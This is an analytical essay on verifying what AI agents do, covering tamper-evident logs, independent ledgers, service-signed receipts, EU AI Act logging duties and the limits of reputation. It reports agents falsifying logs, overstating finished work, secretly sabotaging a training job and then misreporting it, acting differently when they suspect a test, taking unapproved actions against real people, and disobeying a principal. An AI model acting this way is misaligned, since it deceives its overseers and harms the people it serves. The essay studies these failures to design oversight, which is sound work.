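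An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501. The intruder can compute all later keys from it but no earlier ones, because nobody can reverse the hash. So the intruder can't change the first 500 entries without detection. The intruder can't read those entries either, because the machine encrypts each one with a key derived from the same secret. The intruder can delete entries, but the trusted computer will notice the gap at the next connection.

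From entry 501 onwards, the intruder has the right keys and can write anything. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after that point. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a 2006 message in which Kelsey warned that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". That condition is reasonable for a wallet that a thief may one day break into, but much harder to accept for an agent whose operator may have wanted a false log from the start.

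*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a system in which no one ever has to trust the log's keeper. Many programs send events to a central log. After each event, the keeper signs a new root hash, and the program that sent the event passes this root to auditors. The auditors can demand the same short proofs that Certificate Transparency uses for web certificates, either that a particular event is still in the log or that today's log contains everything in yesterday's.

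The method works only if somebody asks for the proofs. A keeper who knows that nobody will check an event can drop it without being caught. Crosby and Wallach also have to assume that programs are trustworthy while submitting events, since a malicious program can submit garbage. If the purchasing agent submits the events, the log preserves whatever the agent chose to report.

| Problem | Hash chain with no outside copy | Changing keys (Schneier and Kelsey) | Audited log (Crosby and Wallach) |
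|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters an entry from before the break-in | Not detected | Detected | Detected |
| An intruder alters an entry from after the break-in | Not detected | Not detected | Detected if auditors have the root |
| The software writes a false entry | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| The software leaves out an action | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

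### What a claim needs before anyone can check it

Financial auditors have long treated the last two rows as separate problems. To test whether recorded payments happened, they start from the company's books and look for outside evidence. They can't find missing payments that way, because those payments aren't in the books, so they start from outside sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and look for each payment in the books.

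Zhao applies this practice to claims about agents. For a claim to be *auditable*, four things must be fixed before anyone reads the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

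The verdict is *contradicted* if the records show that any action broke the policy. It is *supported* only if every action complied and the auditor has evidence that the records cover every action. Otherwise the verdict is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to say which record is missing.

In Zhao's email case, the firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditable version is that every email the agent sent outside the firm in March with an attachment complied with version 3 of a particular policy. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve, before the email is sent, a grant that names the recipient and contains the attachment's hash. The new claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once. The records are again the agent's log, the authorisation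 server's list of grants and the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which allow email to any address and include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | All three records agree about one email | This email complied |
| C | The gateway delivered an email that has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no grant on the server | The March claim is contradicted, if the server's list is complete |
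| D | The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the firm has lost the server's records for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

State A is undecidable because settings determine what an agent can send but don't record what it sent. In state D, reporting a violation would be a mistake, since the lost records may have contained the grant. The auditor should still report the loss as a separate fault.

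State E is the most relevant to the software company's log. The agent's log passes every cryptographic check but is missing one email. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent this one. If the agent did send it, the email would contradict the claim, because the server has no grant for it.

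State C alone settles the March claim. Without it, the firm would still have to match every March delivery to a grant to show that the claim was supported.

### Three conditions and their proofs

Zhao also proves that support is sometimes impossible, however good the agent's own log is. The proofs assume that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their records. They also assume that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them.

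If an agent's log for March lists only emails *a* and *b*, both sent with valid grants, the agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent email *c* without a grant and left it out of the log. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so "undecidable" is the only verdict that isn't wrong in either case.

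Each of Zhao's three conditions follows from this argument:

- *Coverage.* If the agent could have broken the policy without leaving a trace in any independent record, the auditor can always imagine an email like *c*. Support therefore requires evidence that rules out such an email.
- *Authorisation.* Suppose only the agent recorded that a person approved an email. The same entry could exist if nobody had approved it. An independent record must show the approval, including details such as the recipient.
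- *Completeness as well as integrity.* Email *c* never entered the log, so leaving it out breaks no signature and no link in the hash chain. Even an outside copy of the latest hash doesn't help, because it is the hash of a log without *c*.

The proofs are short and hard to fault, but how much they help in practice depends on who counts as independent. In the email case, the gateway and the authorisation server belong to the same firm as the agent, although other teams run them. That may satisfy the firm's own auditor, but a bank in a dispute with the firm might reasonably want a record from somebody else. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, since a gateway's log covers every email only if no email can bypass the gateway.

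Zhao also assumes that the agent never records an action it didn't take. Dropping this assumption wouldn't make support any easier, but the agent's own entry could then no longer help prove a violation.

Draft standards meet these conditions only in part. According to Zhao, a draft on agent identity from an Internet Engineering Task Force working group requires tamper-evident audit records. But its minimum fields include only the requested action, not details such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum by recording that the purchasing agent requested a payment but omitting the account number.

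### Twenty-eight falsified logs

Zhao constructed the case and didn't test the method on real records. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) do provide experimental support for the third condition in *Hearsay*. They studied *harnesses*, the code around a model that calls tools for it and usually also writes the log.

The researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming tool, and then made aider falsify the log while it worked. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it recorded the model as saying that all the tests had passed, which the model had never said. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs. This half of the result was predictable, because the chain covers whatever aider writes to the log.

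The more useful half of the study concerns a second log, or *ledger*, which a separate process kept outside the harness. A harness has to contact the model and act on its surroundings, so the ledger recorded every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Comparing the ledger with the harness's log exposed all 28 falsified logs. Anything that appeared only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's log, and anything that appeared only in the harness's log had been invented or altered.

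In that test, the researchers knew in advance what was false. They also altered other logs in one place each and tested whether the comparison could find the change:

| Test | False logs found | False alarms on honest logs |
|---|---|---|
| aider falsifies its own log | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered logs from five harnesses, some rules added afterwards | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Altered logs from three harnesses, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

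The third row is the fairest test. The second looks better than it should, because there were 37 false alarms when the researchers allowed only the exceptions they had named beforehand. Most of these occurred because the output of a run's last tool never goes back to the model, so it never reached that part of the ledger.

Reading the log carefully was a poor substitute for the ledger. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of unaltered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of altered logs, but also 42% of unaltered ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. When asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, neither of two models could tell logs with a missing reply from faithful ones.

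The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of 28 SWE-agent logs in one set of runs lacked calls that the model had made. The harness had refused those calls, so the logs were missing attempts, not completed actions. An investigator would still want to see those attempts when checking, for example, whether an agent tried to pay a thief.

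Of 365 unaltered logs, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. A reader could not tell which logs were misleading. Dai and colleagues also used language models to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

Checking a log against a ledger can miss invented entries. Researchers gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add invented entries to the logs without being detected. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same log got past the original rules. A stricter rule, which lets each ledger entry account for only one log entry, stopped every attempt in a second round.

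In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model or the ledger received it, so the ledger's copy of the messages also showed a pass. The ledger's record of the test program still contained the failure code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, if the purchasing agent's harness gave the model a false report that an invoice had a matching purchase order, only a record from the purchase-order system would show that it had none.

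The experiments covered programming tasks that took no more than seven minutes, and the researchers ran the ledger themselves. A dishonest software company that controlled its own ledger could rewrite it as easily as its log. To detect this, the researchers compare the ledger with the model provider's copy. All 708 calls in one set of runs matched exactly, but this check works only if the provider keeps a copy and will release it.

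### Receipts from the service that received the action

The manufacturer can't put a ledger on the software company's computers. It could instead collect records from the services that its agent contacts. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives a request signs the receipt:

1. The agent presents an access token, which contains the principal's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
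2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the principal can read it, signs it, and adds it to a public Merkle-tree log.
4. The principal searches the log for receipts that carry the token's hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

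An attacker who controls both the agent and its operator's computers still can't forge a bank's receipt without the bank's private key. Receipts need little storage or computing time. A receipt takes up 467 bytes before the log adds its proof, creating one takes about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and a principal could check 100,000 in about 32 seconds. These measurements leave out the time needed to send receipts to a real public log.

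According to Figuera, no service had adopted Sello in 2026, and none had a reason to. Until most services do, a missing receipt means very little, because the agent may have used a service that doesn't issue them. An agent that acts without contacting any service also leaves no receipts. Figuera suggests that regulators could require receipts, payment systems could refuse to settle without them, or customers might pay more for services that issue them.

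The problem is smaller for payments than for most other actions. Banks already give customers statements of every payment from an account, so the manufacturer can compare its statement with the agent's log. The manufacturer has no similar record of the emails its agent sent through the software company's server, or of the forms it filled in on websites. A principal could also reduce the problem by limiting its agent to services that issue receipts.

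A service can sign a receipt for something that never happened, either by mistake or because it is colluding with a dishonest operator. Figuera's defence is that a real action often involves several services. A genuine purchase might produce receipts from the supplier, the carrier and the bank, so a lone receipt from the supplier would look suspicious. This defence fails if only one service was involved or if all of them collude.

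A receiver is independent of the agent, but it may well be a party to the dispute. If the bank's software sends the $40,000 to the wrong account, the bank's receipt may repeat the error, and the bank has a reason to describe the request in its favour. The manufacturer would be better protected if the agent also signed its request and someone outside the bank kept a copy. Each side would then have a statement signed by the other.

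A thief may also steal a service's signing key. The service can then announce that the key is no longer valid, and principals reject any receipt that entered the log after the announcement. Sello uses the log's time because a thief can write any date into a receipt but can't change when the log accepted it. Principals still accept forged receipts that entered the log between the theft and the announcement.

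**When the public log's operator withholds receipts.** The log can provide proof that it contains a receipt, but this doesn't show that its operator returned every receipt matching a search. If 20 receipts match and the operator returns only 10, those 10 still pass every check. The principal could download and search the whole log, use several logs with different operators, or demand a signed statement that the answer is complete. Sello's first version guarantees none of these, so it moves the completeness problem from the agent's log to the public one without solving it.

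### What records reveal about other people

Sello encrypts the contents of a receipt but not the name of the service that signed it or the hash of the token. Every service that receives a token can compute its hash and look up the other receipts for it. If the purchasing agent used one token everywhere, each supplier could find out which other participating suppliers the manufacturer deals with and how often. Using a separate token for each supplier would prevent this but would mean more work for the principal. The entries in the log are also permanent. If the manufacturer loses its private key, it can never read its past receipts, and anyone who steals the key can read all of them.

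Detailed logs also record what people do. A complete, timed list of the finance manager's approvals shows how the manager spends the working day. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, cite research in which record-keeping for accountability raised concerns about surveillance and met resistance at work. They add that a full log may expose sensitive data, while a summary may leave out the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. They recommend separate views for developers, auditors, users and other people affected, all linked to the same action. Zhao's method helps here too, because a decision rule fixed in advance limits what an independent writer has to keep. In the email case, the mail gateway needs to record the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and the sending program, but not the text of the email.

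### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these must include events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, to monitor it after it goes on sale, and to monitor its operation. The article specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

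Article 14, on human oversight, requires among other things that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Zhao notes that a log of confirmations is evidence of neither. If the finance manager clicked "approve" 200 times in an hour, the log would record 200 approvals but not whether the manager read any of the requests.

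Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty now applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Zhao gives the same dates for Article 14. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it does. Annex III includes hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, so it would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that pays a manufacturer's suppliers.

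Article 12 doesn't specify who must write the log or require anyone to compare it with an outside record. An operator could apparently comply by letting the agent's own harness write and sign everything, which is the arrangement that failed to expose any of the 28 falsified logs. *Record keeping*, a technical guide to the Act, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Standards may fill some of these gaps. Zhao lists an international standard on AI logging that had reached its final draft by September 2026 and a European one that was awaiting approval.

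Developers' public documents describe records of an agent's actions more often than independent checks on them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, manuals and other public documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed that there were records of what the agent did, 4 clearly showed a check by someone sufficiently independent of the agent, and only 1 clearly showed a way for affected people to challenge an action. The sample isn't representative, and developers may have controls that they don't describe in public.

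Zhao proposes that standards require a named second writer for every important type of action, along with regular comparison of the two records. A customer can set the same requirement by contract before any standard does. The manufacturer's contract could name the bank's statement as the second record for payments and the manufacturer's own mail gateway as the second record for emails, and require the software company to explain any difference within a week.

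## What can each approach reveal about a misaligned agent?

A bank statement can show that the purchasing agent sent $40,000 to a particular account, and a log kept outside the agent's software can show which steps led to the payment. Neither shows why the agent made the payment, and the bank needs some idea of the reason to predict what the agent will do next. Three agents that have each made 10,000 small payments without a dispute would have the same reputation score, even if one is honest and very occasionally makes a mistake, another cuts corners and overstates what it has done, and the third behaves perfectly until it has the chance to steal a large sum.

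The honest agent is the easiest to assess. Its mistakes don't depend on how much it could gain, so its record on small payments is a fair guide to how it will handle large ones of a similar kind, and the 3/n limit applies. Checks on each action also work reasonably well. They stop a payment for the wrong amount, though not one that matches a forged invoice.

### An agent that overstates its work

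Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the corner-cutting agent from one safety researcher's daily work, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large tasks, the models often skipped the harder parts, reported that they had finished, and gave a long list of accomplishments that omitted or downplayed the gaps. The problem was worst on difficult work that no program could check. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, a model typically admitted at once that it hadn't. The researcher doubts that the models had a hidden plan and suspects that training rewarded them for work that looked good to graders.

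A purchasing agent of this kind might report that it had compared five suppliers' prices when it had looked up only two. The manufacturer pays somewhat too much, but the goods arrive and nobody complains. The agent may even be rated higher than one that admits it found only two prices. Redwood Research reports a similar problem with AI reviewers. Their assessments could be surprisingly unrelated to real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less. The reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for, and they sometimes missed it even when told.

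Independent records are much better at exposing this agent if its claim is about something another party recorded. If the manufacturer's network gateway logged two price requests, the agent's claim of five is false whether it lied or fooled itself.

The evidence from Redwood Research is one person's experience, on unusually hard tasks and with models that newer ones have replaced. The researcher gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. There is also evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It once gave a model a hacking task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems, which set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its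 detection software may miss some cases.

### The patient thief

The agent that waits is the hardest case for reputation. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. Suppose 1% of the agents that send requests to the bank are patient thieves, which never make a mistake on small payments and always steal large ones. The other 99% are honest and make a mistake once in 10,000 payments on average. The chance that an honest agent completes 10,000 payments without a mistake is

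(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

A patient thief is certain to have such a record. The probability that an agent with 10,000 clean payments is a thief is therefore

(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.37) ≈ 0.027

The perfect record has raised the bank's estimate of the chance that the agent is a thief from 1% to 2.7%, because almost two thirds of honest agents would have made at least one mistake by this point, while all the thieves would still have perfect records.

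On a $40,000 payment, a 2.7% chance of theft is an expected loss of about $1,070. The 3/n limit gave $12, but that figure depends on large payments failing as rarely as small ones. For theft to add no more than $12 to the expected loss, the bank would have to believe from the start that fewer than one agent in 9,000 was a patient thief.

| Clean small payments | Chance that an honest agent has this record | Probability that the agent is a patient thief |
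|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 2.7% |
| 20,000 | 14% | 6.9% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 60% |

Taking the last row literally would be a mistake, because long before 50,000 payments the bank should consider that honest agents may be more reliable than it had assumed. If honest agents make a mistake once in a million payments, 50,000 clean payments raise the probability that the agent is a thief only from 1% to 1.05%.

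But clean payments never lower the probability that the agent is a thief, because a thief is certain to make them and an honest agent can't be more likely to. One genuine mistake would clear an agent, since this kind of thief doesn't make any. If a cleverer thief made harmless mistakes at the same rate as an honest agent, any record of small payments would be equally likely from either, and the bank's estimate would still be 1% after a million payments.

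The bank can learn something only from situations in which a thief would act differently from an honest agent. An agent that has made an honest $40,000 payment doesn't steal at that level, though it may be waiting for $400,000. The bank could also look at other agents. If 1,000 comparable agents had each handled a first large payment and none had stolen it, the 3/n limit would put the share of thieves below about 0.3%. This doesn't work if the agents are copies of one model, because they might all be waiting for the same opportunity.

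### Why a bad rating may not deter it

In the model by Gatta and colleagues, a dishonest operator compares the profit from one theft with the income from years of honest business. An agent with aims outside the market has no such income to lose. It needs a good rating only while the rating gives it access to something it wants. Its operator would still lose business, and perhaps a stake, so the operator has good reason to check whether its agent has such aims. But the operator has the same evidence as the bank, a record of 10,000 clean payments.

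*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a set of case studies by researchers from Anthropic and other organisations, contains a simulated example. The researchers gave models roles as agents in fictional workplaces, searched for scenarios in which the models misbehaved, and measured how often the misbehaviour occurred.

In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional research project at an AI company. According to its instructions, it had been there for two months and had become the team's unofficial technical lead because it was so competent. The team planned training that would remove some of a model's internal representations of itself. Gemini had objected, and the project lead had overruled it and restricted its right to post. In the run that the researchers describe in most detail, Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly,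 the team would restart it. It found that the training program would load a file from a temporary folder without comparing it with the approved one, so it put a file of zeros there. The training ran for three hours and changed nothing. Gemini reported success without mentioning the zeros, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked specifically about unapproved changes.

Gemini had the access it needed because its reputation in this story was excellent. It had nothing to gain from future business, so a threat to its rating would probably have had little effect.

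Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs, and did so secretly in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly in one run. The other ten models never did, but most of them often interfered openly, for example by putting the job on hold and telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 runs and Grok 4.3 in 3.

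These numbers don't estimate how often agents sabotage real work. The researchers were looking for failures and had refined the scenario against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody found a scenario in which it would commit sabotage. A score of zero in 20 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

Gemini raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference far too small to be meaningful. Lynch and colleagues still find it striking that the model with by far the most secret sabotage also raised the possibility of a test most often.

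### Tests that the agent may recognise

If small payments can't expose a patient thief, an assessor could send the agent a fake $40,000 invoice and watch what it does. An honest agent passes, but so does a thief that recognises the test. The value of the test therefore depends almost entirely on how often a thief would recognise it, which the bank doesn't know. If a thief recognises nine fakes out of ten, a single passed test lowers the bank's estimate of the probability that the agent is a thief only from 2.7% to 2.4%. If it recognises half of them, the estimate falls to 1.4%, and if it recognises none, to zero.

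Recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports results from pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

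A model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily believe it is being tested or act on that possibility. The 96% figure also comes only from tests. If the model is just as suspicious during real work, its suspicion doesn't help it choose when to misbehave, and might lead it to behave well in both settings. To misbehave only during real work, an agent must be able to tell real work from a test, so the relevant measure is how much more often it suspects a test during tests than during real work.

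Some evidence suggests that suspecting a test affects what models do. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools to examine the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, this activity suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of the changes in these choices. The objection is fair, since a model might be more careful in a test, or less careful because it thinks nothing is at stake.

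An outside experiment found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less often when told that its task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model, which is the same as Mythos 5.2 but with stronger safeguards, a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence about the benchmark and 7% when the instructions began with it. The same sentence had hardly any effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

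The experiment took a couple of days and used only one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The extra sentence may also have reminded the model that cheating was unwelcome, and responding to a reminder is different from behaving well only when watched. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that a model's beliefs about being measured can greatly affect the measurement.

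The belief can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unapproved actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that nobody came to real harm.

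In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. So a bad test result can't be dismissed just because the model thought nothing was real, since it may make the same mistake in real work.

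Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 are hard to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to confine the model. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The fall from 39% may well be a real improvement. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A bank can't tell from the 3.1% how much of the improvement would remain if the model were sure that nobody was testing it.

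### An outside review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic has tried harder than most companies to argue in writing that its models have no dangerous hidden aims. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, claims, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. The report lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some kinds of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. An agent that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to do harm could take advantage of both limitations.

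Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. Its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models attributes the change to uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

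The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but did neither. The review also concerned catastrophes, so a model could be safe in METR's sense and still steal $40,000. The reviewers neither found a hidden aim nor argued that one was likely. Still, a developer with full access to its own model, its training and its internal activity couldn't satisfy outside experts on this question. That is discouraging for the bank, because a relying party that sees only payments and certificates has much less evidence.

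Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to do well on those tests. So there is currently no accepted test on which to base a certificate that an agent has good aims.

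### What a check on each action catches

Per-action evidence avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require a theory of the agent's motives. If the finance manager's grant names the supplier's account and the bank enforces it, a patient thief can't redirect the $40,000. The same check stops an honest agent that has misread the account number and an agent that an attacker has hijacked. The check works equally well whether the bank puts the probability of a thief at 1% or 50%.

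When Gemini committed sabotage in the fictional laboratory, for example, the training program loaded the replaced file because nobody had programmed it to compare that file's hash with the approved file's. That comparison takes a fraction of a second and would have exposed the replacement however sincere Gemini's objections were. In some runs, though, Gemini rewrote the training program and made up the expected measurements, so the team would also have needed to check the program and take the measurements itself.

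Checks also catch forbidden acts done with good motives. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, a founder who was closing a company asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to tell investors how much money was left to distribute. The figure hid a $35,000 payment the founder had made to himself. In one run, the model discovered the payment, passed the facts to the company's lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. A log of outgoing messages would show that the agent had disobeyed its principal, but not whether it was right to do so.

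### Harm that passes every check

In the first run that Lynch and colleagues describe, GPT-5.5 sent 11 investors individual notices with the misleading figure, wrote a friendly reply to one who thought the sum looked low, and replaced the entry for the $35,000 payment with a vague one. Its principal had requested all of this, so a valid grant would have covered every step. GPT-5.5 refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board's minutes.

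The company's lawyer had written that nobody should send the notices until she had approved the figure, and a mail gateway that required her signature would have stopped them. But someone has to think of such a rule beforehand, and nobody is likely to have a rule against an agent that recommends a supplier whose goods cost $40,000 and are worth $30,000. The manufacturer loses $10,000 even though the finance manager signs the grant, the bank pays the right account, and all the paperwork is in order.

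An agent can also spread harm over many small acts. With a cap of $500 per payment, it can still steal $40,000 in 80 payments. A limit on the running total stops that, but it doesn't stop an agent from slightly favouring one supplier. Suppose the manufacturer buys from two suppliers with equally good offers, so a fair agent would choose each half of the time. A dishonest agent chooses its favourite 60% of the time. Each purchase is defensible on its own. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 95% confidence level, the manufacturer has to examine about 200 purchases. If the agent chooses its favourite only 52% of the time, the manufacturer has to examine almost 5,000.

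Here the manufacturer needs a long history of small transactions, because that is where the misconduct occurs. If somebody knows what an honest agent would have chosen, a track record can expose an agent that takes a little every day, though not one that waits for one big theft. Working out the honest choice may be the harder part, because in practice two suppliers' offers are rarely equal.

Some work is hard to check even one piece at a time, because the checker can't tell good work from bad. The guardrail that passed nearly half of the unsafe examples had this problem with text, and the problem can be worse with research. The researcher at Redwood Research thinks models will very likely keep overstating their work on tasks where human experts often disagree, no program can verify the result, and checking may not be much easier than doing the work. Suppose a model has to pick the better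 of two research plans and agrees with experts only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

A company that used such a model to approve an agent's research plans would have a signed record of every approval, but the approvals would be weak evidence that the plans were good. An agent that wanted the research to fail could submit weak plans and expect many of them to pass. An incompetent agent would get much the same results, so even a careful reader of the records might not be able to tell incompetence from sabotage. The problem is much smaller with invoices, which a program can compare with purchase orders.

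### Whether it is enough to limit what an agent can do

Defenders of checking can reasonably reply that nobody needs to know an agent's motives if the agent can't do much harm. Banks don't know their human customers' motives either. They set limits, require a second signature on large transfers and keep records, and this works well enough even though some customers are thieves. If an agent can spend at most $2,000 before someone reviews its payments, it can steal at most $2,000 before that review, however long it has waited for the chance.

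UK AISI drew a similar lesson from its own incident and now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did for such tests, but it no longer does so. METR's reasoning supports the same conclusion, since its reviewers were reassured mainly by what Anthropic's models couldn't do. That reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, whereas a spending limit that the bank enforces doesn't depend on how capable the agent is.

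The reply is convincing for payments, deletions and other acts that a rule can describe in advance, but only if the agent is unable to exceed the limit. If an agent is told not to spend more than $500 but can spend $50,000, safety still depends on its restraint, as it did when Mythos 5 had access to the real internet.

The reply is weaker when the agent also supplies the information behind a decision. If the finance manager approves the $40,000 payment after reading the agent's summary of three offers, the agent has influenced the payment without touching any money. The manufacturer could forbid the agent to write summaries, but then the manager would have to read all the offers, which was the agent's job. Limits can make an agent's actions safe without making its advice safe, and many people want agents mainly for their judgement. To trust that advice, the manufacturer still needs evidence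 about the agent itself. The best available evidence is often a record of how its earlier recommendations turned out, although a misaligned agent that was patient enough could have given good advice every time.

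## When is checking worth its cost, and what is reputation still good for?

Every check on an agent's actions costs something and delays honest business. A check is worth making if

cost of the check < probability of harm × loss × chance that the check catches it

Suppose that 0.03% of the purchasing agent's payments are harmful, which is the upper limit supported by a record of 10,000 comparable payments with no harm, and that a check catches 90% of harmful payments. The bank can then spend up to 0.0003 × $40,000 × 0.9 = $10.80 on checking the $40,000 payment, but only about a tenth of a cent on checking a $5 purchase. Software that compares a request with a grant may be cheap enough for both, but a $1.30 cryptographic proof could make sense only for the larger payment.

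The loss in this rule is the money that can't be recovered. If the bank could usually recover half of a stolen payment, the check would be worth only $5.40. The loss should also include what other people lose, because a bank that pays for the checks while its customers bear the cost of theft will otherwise check too little.

A second check is worth less than the first. If the first misses one harmful payment in ten, an independent second check with the same miss rate is worth at most $1.08. The second check is worth almost nothing if it misses the same harmful payments as the first, as it would if both compared the payment with the same forged invoice.

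Stopping good payments also costs money. If 0.03% of payments are harmful, a check that stops 1% of good payments stops about 37 of them for each harmful one it catches. If each mistake costs $20 to sort out, this adds an average of 20 cents to the cost of each check.

### When the agent can choose its moment

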